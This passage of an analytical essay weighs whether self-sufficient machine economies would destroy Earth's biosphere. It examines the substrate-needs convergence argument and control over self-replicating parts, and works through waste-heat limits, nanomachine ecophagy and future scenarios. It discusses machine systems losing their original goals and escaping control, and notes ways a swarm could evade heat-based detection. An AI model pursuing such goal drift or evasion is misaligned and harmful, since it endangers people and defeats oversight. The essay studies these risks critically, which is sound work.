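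It is also unclear why a danger so far off would affect what machines do now. Lovelock thought cyborgs would think about 10,000 times faster than people, so 300 million years would seem to them like 3 trillion. Machines that planned only a few centuries ahead would ignore the Sun's brightening, and any that planned for the whole period would have time to build a shade. Lovelock's case is stronger if it rests on the cooling that life provides today, which machines would lose if they killed the biosphere. But weathering changes the amount of carbon dioxide in the air over hundreds of thousands of years, so they would have ample time to replace that cooling by crushing and spreading rock themselves.

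Some chips withstand temperatures that would kill any animal, so whether heat would harm electronics depends on the hardware. Machines would still have a reason to keep the planet cool, because air and water carry away their waste heat. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), Anders Sandberg explains that a data centre on the ground uses the whole top of the atmosphere as its radiator. A data centre in orbit needs its own radiator, which sheds heat slowly if it is kept cool enough for computer chips. This favours staying on Earth, at least for a time, though a sterile planet with an ocean and an atmosphere would cool the machines just as well.

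Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that nowhere else in the solar system would be better than the Earth, though he said the cyborgs might eventually find a way to move. His claim applies better to organisms than to machines, which don't need air and can use the stronger, uninterrupted sunlight in space. Sandberg expects people will eventually want a superintelligence's data centres in orbit, despite the problem of cooling them there, because a growing civilisation would otherwise warm the planet.

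The words "initially at least" are therefore an important qualification. In the Nautilus extract, Lovelock hopes that humans and the rest of organic life can enjoy a "peaceful retirement" during the first stage of a transition to inorganic life, but he also writes that the new epoch will mark the end of nearly 4 billion years of biological life on Earth. So he was predicting only temporary coexistence. The brightening Sun doesn't explain why machines would need organic life during that early stage, because in their first century it would brighten by a negligible amount, about one part in 100 million. Early machines would need organic life for human labour, which is unrelated to the Sun.

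### From self-repair to a lethal Earth

Lovelock expected his cyborgs to evolve by Darwinian selection, so that whichever left the most offspring would succeed. Landry and Ellen start from much the same idea in their argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material that a mind or organism consists of. In *Substrate Needs Convergence* (2024), Will Petillo limits the theory to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time, which excludes today's AI because it depends on human industry. For machines that do qualify, the theory holds that coexistence with biological life is impossible in principle and that the only safe course is never to build them.

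Petillo also wrote the clearest summary of the argument, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, with editing help from Ellen. "Alignment" is the effort to give AI goals that are compatible with human ones. The summary has nine steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. No system, however intelligent, can completely sense, model and control the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that it cannot foresee.
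3. Some of these effects will lead parts of the system to favour growth more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours such parts over those that serve the system's original goals.
5. Holding back this selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, the parts that best meet their own needs replace the rest.
7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life need incompatible physical conditions.
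8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machines therefore expand until they destroy all organic life as a side effect, whatever goals they started with.

This chain does not require any machine to want growth. Suppose one type of pump controller orders spare parts slightly earlier than necessary. Its pumps break down less often, so other industrial plants copy its settings, and the economy uses a little more metal than anyone planned. Over thousands of such changes, the economy drifts towards whatever keeps its parts running and multiplying.

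The variation that selection works on can come from flipped bits, code that the system learns from its inputs, new arrangements of hardware, and old components connected in new ways, according to Petillo. Ellen adds that intellectual work and reproduction are hard to separate in machines, because new code can pass straight to new hardware, and factories will reproduce some hardware faster than other hardware. A single AI in charge of everything would not escape the problem, because selection acts on components, and the AI would still contain many that could spread at different rates.

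Petillo compares a part that escapes control to a cancer cell that escapes the immune system. An AI might be better than an immune system at stopping such parts because it is intelligent, or worse because it is so large and complex, and Petillo leaves open which is more likely. Size alone doesn't settle the question, because elephants have far more cells than humans but have evolved stronger defences and do not die of cancer more often. But cancer harms its host, whereas some growth-seeking parts would make the machine economy as a whole more robust, so the system might have no reason of its own to remove them.

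One of the later steps, the claim that machines and living things have incompatible physical needs, is weaker than it looks. Petillo's evidence is that making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals deadly to humans, and that industry has damaged the environment as it has expanded. But a chip factory needs those conditions only in small spaces, mostly sealed inside furnaces and other equipment, and people work a few metres away. Machines would have to cover, heat or poison most of the Earth to make all of it lethal, and that depends on growth without limit. The claim about physical needs therefore adds little to the argument unless the claim about uncontrollable selection is also true.

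Petillo does identify a real difference between machines and people. Humans also damage their surroundings, but they have a reason to stop because they die if they go too far. Self-sufficient machines would have no such built-in reason to protect organic life, though Lovelock's argument would give them one if it worked.

### Can a system control its own parts?

Both defenders and critics of the theory regard the claim about control as the crux. If a machine civilisation could detect and correct unwanted changes well enough, selection would have little effect and the conclusion would not follow. Petillo gives an intuition for the claim but leaves out the proof. When a reader asked where to find the proof, a defender replied that the reasoning uses an unfamiliar analytical language, and that there was no point in moving to a formal version until people understood the premises.

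Petillo draws on physics to suggest that an AI acting on the whole world would face a problem like predicting the paths of three bodies orbiting one another. A tiny error in measuring the bodies' positions grows until the forecast is useless. The pressure of a gas in a box, by contrast, is easy to predict even though nobody can track every molecule, because the molecules' motions average out.

But controlling something doesn't require a long forecast. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather, because it measures the temperature and reacts. Petillo's own example, the SOHO solar observatory, works the same way. It spent decades near a point between the Earth and the Sun where an undisturbed spacecraft drifts away at an increasing rate. Its operators kept it in place with occasional thruster burns, which could be small because they were made before the drift had grown large.

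A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* makes the objection more generally, arguing that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. A superintelligence could do what careful engineers do, such as working well below its limits and devoting more resources to backups. Another commenter says that a superintelligence that let such errors pile up would have to be incompetent. A defender answers that better use of resources would not help because the task is impossible for any system, but this assumes the claim in dispute.

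Sandberg points to a mathematical result that favours the critics. John von Neumann, one of the pioneers of computing, wanted to build a larger machine when engineers feared that its valves would always be breaking down. His solution was to replace one logic gate with three and take a majority vote. If each gate fails with probability p, independently of the others, the vote goes wrong with probability

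3p² − 2p³.

If three gates each fail independently 1 percent of the time, a majority vote among them fails about 0.03 percent of the time. A second vote among three such groups fails about once in 4 million times. The voting circuits can fail too, so the method works only when the basic error rate is below a certain threshold. Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute that AI might cross a similar threshold within a few years, and that redundancy could then make it far more reliable. He also said that nobody knows where the threshold is.

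Defenders of the theory accept that error correction works for individual bits, but argue that a perfect copy of a program can still have effects its designers never considered. A control system can act only on effects that it can detect, model, evaluate and correct, while selection acts on every effect that helps a part to persist. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, another summary of the theory, describes a feedback loop in which some uncontrolled effects help to maintain or copy the hardware that caused them, and that hardware then produces more of the same effects. Copies of one program also share its flaws, so a majority vote among them may miss an error that they all make.

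This is a fair point about what inspectors can miss, but the outcome also depends on speed. Suppose that an unwanted variant of some component spreads at a rate s because of its advantage, and that inspectors find and remove copies at a rate d. Its numbers then change roughly as

N(t) = N₀ e^((s − d)t).

If the variant has a 5 percent annual advantage and inspectors miss it entirely, it could grow from one component in a billion to a majority in about 400 years. If inspectors remove 10 percent of the copies each year, it dies out. Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. The first case shows that such a timescale is possible if nothing holds the variant back, but leaves open whether anything would.

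The critics are more convincing on this point, because growth is hard to hide. A variant that spreads through the economy uses more metal, land and electricity, and a machine civilisation could audit all of these without understanding what each component was doing. Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute that energy use would have to rise about a hundredfold for its waste heat alone to warm the world by about one degree. Growth on that scale would go unchecked only if the auditors no longer noticed it or no longer cared.

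They might stop caring. Each increase could look useful at the time, and auditors' standards could also drift over the centuries. No one has kept a complex system faithful to a fixed goal for even a thousand years, so there is little historical reason to expect that it could be done for a million. Landry and Ellen have described a plausible way for a machine economy to lose its original goals, but they have not shown that every such economy must. Claiming that this loss is impossible in principle to prevent requires a proof that other people can check.

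### Leaving Earth, and living together

Critics also object that machines don't have to stay on Earth, since they could use the rest of the solar system. Defenders reply that machines would not all make the same decision. Some would leave, but those that stayed would not have to spend resources on leaving and could go on multiplying. Ellen similarly argues that even if many machines cared for people, a fairly small group that did not could treat humans as a resource or decide that keeping them takes too many resources.

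The defenders are right that emigration alone would not protect the biosphere. Space has far more sunlight and room than Earth, but the first machines' factories, mines and power stations would already be here. Either a shared goal or enforcement by other machines would have to stop those that stayed from expanding. So this objection also depends on whether machines can control their own population.

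Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute that he doesn't readily accept Landry's view that a technosphere will always outcompete the biosphere. He thinks much depends on who controls the technosphere and on the economics and goals behind what gets built. Natural evolution can only move through small changes that each help an organism survive, whereas engineers can abandon the balloon and design an aeroplane. Intelligent choice may therefore shape technology more than selection does, although Sandberg adds that designers also compete and copy one another, which is a form of evolution too. His reply weakens the claim that selection must decide the outcome, but it leaves open what the designers would choose.

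Another reply is that very different organisms have often become partners. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and now neither the mitochondria nor our cells can survive alone. If two microbes could come to depend on each other in this way, perhaps machines and organic life could too.

Ellen asks what physical, intellectual or reproductive labour organic life could offer machines. Machines already move heavier loads than muscles can and work in heat that would kill an animal. Standardised hardware processes information faster than brains and shares it more easily. Machines and living things have nothing in common in reproduction, because the places that make machine parts are toxic to living bodies. Ellen also thinks that combinations of human and machine would not last, because the organic parts would hold back the machine parts.

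Ellen may be underestimating human labour. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, as long as the other can do something at a lower relative cost. Pueyo makes this kind of argument in suggesting that humans might remain cheaper for simple work because they are made of common elements. The argument fails if the land that feeds a worker would earn more under solar panels. Working horses could still pull carts after lorries spread, but their numbers collapsed because they cost more to keep than their work was worth.

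More importantly, living things can be useful to machines without working for them, as plants are when they release oxygen. The better test of a possible partnership is therefore everything industry gets from the biosphere, and how hard each item would be to replace.

### What industry gets from the biosphere

The table gives rough energy costs for the substitutes. They leave out the equipment, which also needs materials and maintenance.

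| Service | Present use | Substitute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | Burning fuel; making steel | Electric power in place of fuel; oxygen from splitting water | 20 megajoules or more per kilogram of oxygen |
| Fresh water | Cooling, washing and chemical processes | Desalinated seawater; cooling with air or seawater | 4 kilojoules per litre, plus pumping |
| Biological materials | Timber, natural rubber, and charcoal for smelting silicon | Metals and synthetic polymers; carbon from carbon dioxide | At least 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon |
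| Food for human workers | Labour that machines cannot yet do | Robots; food from microbes that feed on hydrogen | About 120 watts of food energy per worker, before production losses |
| Help with cooling the planet | Stable temperatures for industry | A sunshade; crushed rock that absorbs carbon dioxide | About 2 percent of present world energy use for each 1 percent of sunlight blocked, with heavy panels |

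Oxygen production is one of the least urgent services that living things provide. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate the supply would last some 30,000 years, far longer than the fuel. If every organism on Earth died and rotted, the decay would use up less than 1 percent. Reactions with rocks and volcanic gases would remove the rest over millions of years. The loss might benefit a machine economy that ran on electricity, since oxygen corrodes metal.

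Replacing fresh water would take little energy, by Kleidon's figures for desalination. Biological materials are a harder case, partly because some of their uses are unexpected. Smelters make silicon, the raw material of computer chips and most solar panels, by heating quartz with carbon, and part of that carbon often comes from woodchips and charcoal. Each kilogram of silicon takes nearly a kilogram of carbon. Coal and coke also work, but they come from ancient plants and will eventually run out. Machines could then recover carbon from the air or from limestone, using an amount of energy comparable to that needed to smelt the silicon itself. Chips and panels would take more energy to produce, but machines could still make them.

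Past life also left mineral deposits that machines could use whether or not the biosphere survived. Much of the world's iron ore formed after early microbes released oxygen into the sea, and many limestones consist of shells. Killing the organisms alive today would leave these deposits in place and end only the slow formation of new ones, which mining already outpaces.

Food matters most in the near term, because machines still rely on human technicians. Even 100 million workers would need only about 12 gigawatts of food energy, less than a thousandth of present human energy use. Microbes could turn hydrogen into protein, which would shrink the living system that machines relied on, but machines would still depend on the microbes and the people. Only robots that could do all the workers' jobs would end this dependence.

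Machines would now stop without the biosphere, mainly because they depend on people. Once they no longer needed people, whether to keep most of the biosphere's other services would depend on cost. A forest that cools the air and supplies carbon might be worth keeping where land was plentiful, but perhaps not where a solar farm would bring in more. This protection would vary from place to place and be much weaker than Lovelock had in mind.

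### Life as a backup

A prudent machine civilisation might also keep the biosphere as insurance. In the Nautilus extract, Lovelock argues that electronic life can't arise from the ordinary chemistry of a planet and needs organic life to bring it about. If he is right, and every machine on Earth somehow failed, only living things could evolve another species able to build more.

A biological backup would take a long time to produce new engineers, if it ever did. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that evolution took 3.7 billion years to produce an intelligent species from the first life forms, and that this required a chain of staggeringly improbable events. He also estimated that the Earth will overheat in several hundred million years, so a backup of microbes would almost certainly be too late. One that included mammals would have a better chance, since the ancestors of humans were small, shrew-like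 animals 66 million years ago, but nothing guarantees that evolution would produce engineers again.

The new species would not restore what the machines had lost, either. Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute about an argument by a colleague, Karim Jebari, on whether a backup of civilisation should preserve survivors or what makes the civilisation unique. The richer a society is, the less its environment dictates its culture, and the less likely anyone is to arrive at the same culture again. A species that evolved millions of years later might build computers, but it would have no reason to share the old machines' goals. Dormant factories on the Moon, with copies of the machines' designs and records, could restore both the computers and the goals much sooner.

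Living things would still be useful against a failure that spread through every machine, such as a hidden flaw in a shared design, because bacteria and mammals would be immune to it. But machines could get much of the same protection by keeping several unrelated designs and storing them apart. If they also wanted a living reserve, it would only need to be large enough to sustain its animals and plants, which might leave most of the planet's land for other uses.

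## Calculations of how much heat the Earth can carry

A machine economy that kept growing on Earth would eventually have to deal with its own heat, whether or not it needed living things. How soon depends on how fast its power use grew and how much the planet warms for each extra watt. Future growth rates are guesswork, but the warming can be estimated with a short physics calculation.

### The energy balance

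Balbi and Lingam start from the rule that a planet at a steady temperature loses energy as fast as it gains it. The Earth's surface gains energy from sunlight, from infrared radiation that the atmosphere emits back down, and from waste heat. It loses energy by radiating. In watts per square metre,

S(1 − A)/4 + ½εσT⁴ + Q = σT⁴.

S is the sunlight at Earth's distance (1,361), A is the share that the planet reflects (about 0.3), and dividing by four spreads the light over the whole globe. The atmosphere absorbs a share ε of the surface's infrared radiation and returns half of it. Q is the waste heat, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, which links a surface's temperature to the power it radiates. Moving the atmosphere's term to the right gives

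S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴, where τ = 1 − ε/2.

With no waste heat, the surface has its ordinary temperature T₀, about 288 K (15 °C). Dividing the equation with waste heat by the one without it removes τ and σ, and what remains is a formula for the warming:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1].

While waste heat is small, each watt per square metre of it warms the surface by about 0.3 K. People now use roughly 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, so their waste heat warms the planet by about 0.012 K. The greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much heat as people release by using energy.

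Local effects are already much larger. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of waste heat in cities, traces the earliest estimate to Eaton, who in 1878 used London's coal consumption to calculate how fast waste heat was warming the city. Including body heat and other sources, the estimate was 1.4 K an hour. London did not keep warming at that rate because wind carries a city's heat away. The planet as a whole can lose heat only by radiating it to space.

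Balbi and Lingam tested their formula against detailed climate simulations for the continental United States and western Europe, assuming 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat there in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The formula therefore somewhat underestimates warming even for small amounts of heat, but it is close enough for rough estimates.

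### Why the source of the power matters

The formula treats every joule as extra heat for the surface. That is true of fuels and reactors, and also of power beamed down from space, because that sunlight would have missed the Earth. Solar panels on the ground add only the heat that comes from their being darker than the surface beneath. If panels reflect a share Aₚ of the light that hits them, then

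added heat = light absorbed by the panels × (A − Aₚ)/(1 − Aₚ).

Perfectly black panels add 0.3 joules of heat for each joule they collect, compared with a full joule from a reactor or a beam.

The comparison favours panels, because it assumes they turn all the light they absorb into electricity. A black panel with 20 percent efficiency, on ground that reflects 30 percent of sunlight, adds 1.5 joules of heat for each joule of electricity. A nuclear power station adds about three, because it turns only a third of its heat into electricity. A good receiver for beamed power might add only slightly more than one joule, which would make it better than ordinary panels in a bright desert. At sea, where the water is nearly as dark as a panel, solar power would add very little heat.

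Solar panels on the ground could collect at most 173,000 terawatts, even if they were perfect and covered the whole planet. That would warm the Earth by about 27 K, while reactors releasing the same power would warm it by about 70 K.

### Two thresholds and how soon growth would reach them

Balbi and Lingam chose two levels of warming as danger points. The lower one, about 6 K, comes from ecological models by Strona and Bradshaw in which rapid warming of that size caused a global collapse of biodiversity. Balbi and Lingam had considered 12 K, at which heat stress could make large regions uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. They decided it might be too high because species depend on one another, so ecosystems can fail before each species reaches its own limit.

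The upper threshold, about 42 K of warming, would bring the average surface temperature to around 330 K (57 °C). At about this temperature a planet may enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which water vapour rises high enough for ultraviolet light to break it apart and the hydrogen escapes to space. The oceans would then begin to shrink, but would take many millions of years to disappear.

The table shows how much power would cause each level of warming, calculated with the formula, starting from 20 terawatts and assuming that all of it adds heat. The last row comes from Nachtrieb and Smith (2026). *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* sets its "Kelvin limit" at a surface temperature of 373 K, the boiling point of water.

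| Warming | Power (terawatts) | Multiple of today | Doublings | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 1,700 | 85 | 6.4 | 450 |
| 6 K (ecological collapse) | 10,400 | 520 | 9.0 | 630 |
| 12 K (heat stress in mammals) | 21,500 | 1,080 | 10.1 | 700 |
| 42 K (loss of water begins) | 88,000 | 4,400 | 12.1 | 840 |
| 85 K ("Kelvin limit") | 220,000 | 11,000 | 13.4 | 940 |

If power use doubled every year, as it might in an industrial explosion (very fast growth once robots build the factories that build more robots), the 6 K threshold would be 9 years away and the 42 K threshold 12. If power use grew at about 2 percent a year, its average since 1964, the 6 K threshold would be about 315 years away.

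The exact threshold makes little difference to these dates. If ecosystems could stand 12 K of warming instead of 6, a civilisation that doubled its energy use every year would gain one year. Switching entirely to perfect black panels on the ground would raise the power available at 6 K from 10,400 to about 35,000 terawatts, which is less than two doublings. The growth rate matters far more. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned that, at the growth rates of the time, heat from human energy use would rival the Sun's in less than 200 years. Growth has slowed since then, pushing the date back by centuries.

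If power use grew very fast, the oceans would delay the warming a little. The formula gives the temperature the planet would eventually reach, but water takes time to heat. If power use doubled every year until it reached 10,400 terawatts, machines would by then have released about 5 × 10²³ joules in total. Even if none of that heat had escaped to space, it would warm the top 100 metres of the oceans by only about 3 K. The full 6 K of warming would come a year or more later, and by then power use would have doubled again.

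Balbi and Lingam's limit of under 1,000 years at 1 percent annual growth in energy use holds only for the lower of their two warming thresholds. They count from 1800, when the world used about 0.7 terawatts. From that starting point, energy use would reach the 6 K threshold after about 970 years and the 42 K threshold after about 1,180.

The paper also puts a ceiling of 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale for a civilisation confined to an Earth-like planet. This ceiling is based on the extra heat that would take a planet from the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone to the hot inner edge. But 0.9 on the scale is 1,000 terawatts, which by the paper's formula would warm the Earth by only 0.6 K. The 6 K threshold falls at 1.0 and the 42 K threshold at 1.1. The lower ceiling looks like a mistake, and elsewhere the paper gives the ceiling as about 1.

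### Where the formula fails

The formula holds τ constant as the surface warms, but air holds about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree of warming, and water vapour traps infrared radiation. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. The formula gives 1.1 K of warming for that increase, whereas climate models that include water vapour and other feedbacks give about 3 K. If waste heat had the same effect watt for watt, 6 K of warming would take only about 3,800 terawatts. Waste heat growing by 1 percent a year would reach that level a century sooner than the table shows, and waste heat doubling every year would reach it a year and a half sooner. Balbi and Lingam say that their warming figures are probably too low.

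The formula fails at higher temperatures, when the air is thick with water vapour. The infrared that reaches space then comes from high, cool layers whose temperature barely changes as the surface warms, so the planet can't radiate more than roughly 300 watts per square metre, however hot the ground gets. Sunlight already supplies about 240. Another 60 or so from machines, about 30,000 terawatts, could start a runaway greenhouse, in which warming continues until the oceans have evaporated. The simple formula gives only 17 K of warming at that power. Clouds could raise or lower the threshold, but the Earth almost certainly could not settle at the temperatures in the last two rows of the table.

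A runaway greenhouse would still need time to evaporate the oceans, which have a mass of 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms. Heating a kilogram of seawater from 4 °C to 100 °C takes about 400 kilojoules, and turning it into steam takes another 2,260. Boiling away the oceans would therefore take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, roughly the Sun's entire output for nine or ten seconds. Even if none of the heat escaped, supplying that much energy would take almost 6 million years at 20 terawatts, or about 950 years at the rate Earth absorbs sunlight. If machines started at 20 terawatts and doubled their energy use every year, they could do it in about 22 years, but in the last year they would be using more than 400 times the sunlight that reaches the planet. On that schedule, ecosystems would collapse more than a decade before the oceans boiled away.

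### Heat as the limit on a machine economy

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, asks what would stop a robot economy from building more factories once it no longer needed human workers. He considers three possible limits: land for solar panels, metals and heat. Better mining could extend the supply of metals, and nuclear power could get around the shortage of land. But heat would still limit the number of reactors, and Shulman notes that too many would eventually boil the oceans. The programme's summary of the interview goes further and calls waste heat the limit that is "toughest to engineer your way out of".

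A civilisation with working fusion reactors would overheat the Earth long before it ran short of fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in seawater holds 15.8 trillion exajoules, over 20 million times as much as all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. It would last almost 50 million years at a consumption rate of 10,400 terawatts.

Shulman estimates that machines could harvest 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or come close to whatever energy use the planet can sustain. By his estimate, this would provide a million watts for every person alive. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a body on about 100. Hardware as efficient as biology could therefore give each person AI labour equivalent to 50,000 human brains, or 10,000 human-sized robots.

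Shulman's budget of 5 to 10 percent of sunlight is 10,000 to 20,000 terawatts, the level at which Balbi and Lingam expect ecosystems to collapse. If reactors supplied this power, the Earth would warm by 6 to 11 K according to the formula. The solar panels Shulman has in mind, which are 40 to 50 percent efficient, would add 25 to 40 percent less heat than reactors on bright ground, and far less at sea. His budget is therefore plausible for an economy that runs on floating solar farms, but an economy that runs on reactors could not use that much power and keep today's biosphere.

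Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, set a stricter heat budget to work out how many microscopic robots the planet could support. He allowed 1,000 terawatts for all human technology, which he called a fairly liberal estimate. Climatologists had speculated that about twice as much might melt the polar ice caps. Active nanorobots give off around 10 million watts per cubic metre, so the world could run about 100 million tonnes of them, or 10 kilograms and 100 kilowatts for each of 10 billion people.

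Freitas and Shulman use similar physics, and their heat budgets differ mostly because they would accept different amounts of warming. Any heat budget would have to cover the whole world, because heat released in one country warms all the others. Shulman suggests that states might receive heat quotas, perhaps in proportion to their populations. A state that ignored its quota could outgrow those that kept to theirs, so quotas would need enforcement.

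### Machines that eat the biosphere

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) applies the same reasoning to ecophagy, the consumption of the biosphere by self-copying machines. These machines would use living things only as a source of both carbon and fuel, whereas ordinary rock contains very little usable energy.

If heat were no obstacle, a robot that copied itself every 100 seconds could in theory convert all living matter in about two hours. But Freitas estimates that building the robots releases around 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram, and half of the building happens in the last doubling. To keep global warming to about 4 K, that doubling would have to take some 20 months. If the robots could work at a surface temperature of 100 °C, it could take less than two weeks. Above that temperature, living tissue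 boils and becomes harder for the robots to digest. Freitas concludes that defenders who kept watch could detect a fast swarm early by its heat.

In *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, a message to a mailing list, the programmer Peter McCluskey (2000) soon pointed out ways for a swarm to get around this limit. It could carry heat from its front edge back to land it had already stripped, or leave the chemical steps that release the most heat until last. More importantly, it wouldn't have to convert everything at once. A robot that turned a tenth of the nearby living matter into copies of itself and stored the rest could spread about ten times faster and still kill the plants and animals. McCluskey argued that the limit should depend on the least energy needed to kill living things. He also doubted that early detection would be enough, since people often spot wildfires and epidemics early and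 still fail to stop them.

On Freitas's own numbers, too, heat would probably limit the speed of ecophagy less tightly than he thought. The paper applies the 100 megajoules to every kilogram of living matter, although only 23 percent of that mass is carbon that could end up in robots, and the last doubling would build only half of those robots. Counting only the robots built in that doubling would cut the 20 months to a little over two, though breaking down the rest of the material would release some heat as well. The heat limit doesn't protect the biosphere from a slower swarm. Freitas estimates that machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter a year to outpace regrowth, which is far slower than the 20-month schedule.

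### Whom the limit binds

The 6 K threshold matters to a civilisation only if it wants to keep people or ecosystems alive. Heat-tolerant machines might carry on well past it. They would still pay for the heat, and one cost follows from the physics of computing. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, cite Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least

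E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the hardware. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The minimum rises in proportion to temperature, so hardware that ran 42 K hotter would pay about 15 percent more per bit.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) estimate in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* that logic operations on real chips release around 100,000 times as much heat as Landauer's minimum. By closing that gap, engineers could in principle multiply the world's computing almost 100,000 times without any extra heat. But if demand for computing doubled every year, it would use up that improvement in 17 years. Computing that never erased a bit could avoid Landauer's minimum, though only by running slowly.

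For chips like today's, cooling would be a bigger problem than the rise in the minimum. If a chip has to stay below 85 °C, air or water that starts at 15 °C can warm by up to 70 degrees. Coolant that starts at 57 °C can warm by only 28 degrees, so pumps would have to move two and a half times as much of it to remove the same heat. Very small machines would also make more errors. Freitas cites a nanoscale force sensor that gives a wrong reading 0.2 percent of the time at 300 K, 3 percent at 500 K and 16 percent at 1,000 K. Warming of 42 K would make little difference to such a device.

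Tolerating heat would give machines little extra time. Suppose they could work on a planet with a surface temperature of 500 K (227 °C). By the simple formula, which overstates how much heat a steamy planet can lose, they could use about 94 times as much power as at the 6 K threshold. That allows between six and seven more doublings, or about 460 years at 1 percent growth. Machines that kept growing would therefore reach their own limit soon after passing the limit for life. They might also have practical reasons to stop earlier. If the ice caps melted, the sea would eventually rise by some 65 metres and flood coastal ports, power stations and data centres.

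Shading the planet would also let it carry more waste heat, one watt for each watt of sunlight blocked. Offsetting 10,400 terawatts would take about 11 million square kilometres of shade in space, slightly more than the area of Canada. Freitas rejects sunscreens, arguing that they would devastate photosynthesis and do little to reduce heat at the surface. The harm to photosynthesis is a good reason for people to avoid deep shade, but it would not deter machines that had no interest in plants. The second objection is hard to reconcile with the energy balance, in which absorbed sunlight and waste heat count equally. Shading would take some light from solar farms on the ground, so it suits a civilisation that runs on fusion.

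### Will heat be the bottleneck within decades?

Zhu and Zhu expect heat to become a problem much sooner. Their first paper claims that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the ultimate bottleneck of the coming decades will be thermodynamics and the Earth's finite capacity for heat, ahead of data or capital. The second paper puts a date on the danger. It takes 0.3 °C as the warming that remains before the planet passes 1.5 °C, and multiplies it by the heat needed to warm the climate system by one degree:

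0.3 °C × 4.76 × 10²³ joules per °C ≈ 1.42 × 10²³ joules.

The Earth is currently gaining about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so it would use up this margin in 6.5 years.

The arithmetic is right, but almost none of the heat comes from machines. The Earth is gaining energy mainly because greenhouse gases trap heat. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) puts all direct waste heat from human society at 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, one thirty-sixth of the Earth's yearly energy gain. Waste heat alone would take more than 230 years to fill the same margin, even if none of it escaped to space. Data centres release 0.13 terawatts of heat, about one part in 5,000 of the yearly gain.

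In one of Zhu and Zhu's scenarios, uncontrolled growth in computing shortens the 6.5 years to 4 or 5. This would require AI to release an average of 200 to 430 terawatts over the period, which is 10 to 20 times humanity's total energy use today. They acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause of today's imbalance and that AI's heat is currently a minor factor.

Nachtrieb and Smith's broader claim about the coming decades depends on growth rates. They report that AI's electricity demand has grown by about 15 percent a year over the past five years. If data centres started at 0.13 terawatts and kept growing at that rate, they would warm the planet by about 0.005 K in 30 years and by 1 K in nearly 70. For total energy use to cause 1 K of warming within 30 years, it would have to grow by about 16 percent a year, eight times its recent rate. Energy use could grow that fast in an industrial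 explosion, and if Shulman is right that energy equipment could eventually double in about a month, it might reach the limit less than a year after such growth began. Without an industrial explosion, greenhouse gases will remain a far more urgent problem than waste heat for the rest of this century.

### Scenarios in which growth moves elsewhere

All these dates assume that growth continues and stays on Earth. Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues questioned both assumptions in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, the study that produced the ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now. They combined different political, economic, social and technological conditions into 5,760 possible futures, removed the inconsistent ones, and grouped the rest. A language model helped draft the scenario descriptions.

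Five of the ten scenarios have stopped growing, and one swings between growth and collapse. Three others grow by 0.12 to 0.35 percent a year. The most energy-hungry of these three, "Sword of Damocles", uses about 630 terawatts across several planets. If it used all of that on Earth, the waste heat would cause less than 0.4 K of warming. Its carbon dioxide would be a much bigger threat, at 30,000 parts per million compared with about 420 today. In the scenario, people dim the sunlight to prevent a runaway greenhouse effect.

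"Deus Ex Machina" is the only scenario that grows at nearly 1 percent a year, and the only one in which AI drives the growth. A sentient AI civilisation leaves Earth, transforms Mars and Venus, and builds collectors around the Sun. It uses about 320,000 terawatts. Releasing that much heat on Earth would warm the planet by more than 100 K, but the machines release it elsewhere, so the biosphere survives. Humans live on a restored Earth with a few pieces of technology the machines left behind.

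The scenario shows that rapid machine growth and a living Earth are compatible in theory if the growth happens away from Earth, but it is not evidence that machines would choose to leave. The authors describe their scenarios as plausible stories, assign them no probabilities, and assume from the start that humans survive. They also calculate energy use at 75 gigajoules per person a year, enough for a comfortable human life today, and use the same figure for the AI civilisation's 200 trillion inhabitants. A follow-up study, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, notes that all ten scenarios favour spreading through space over using more energy, and that a civilisation with the opposite priority is possible.

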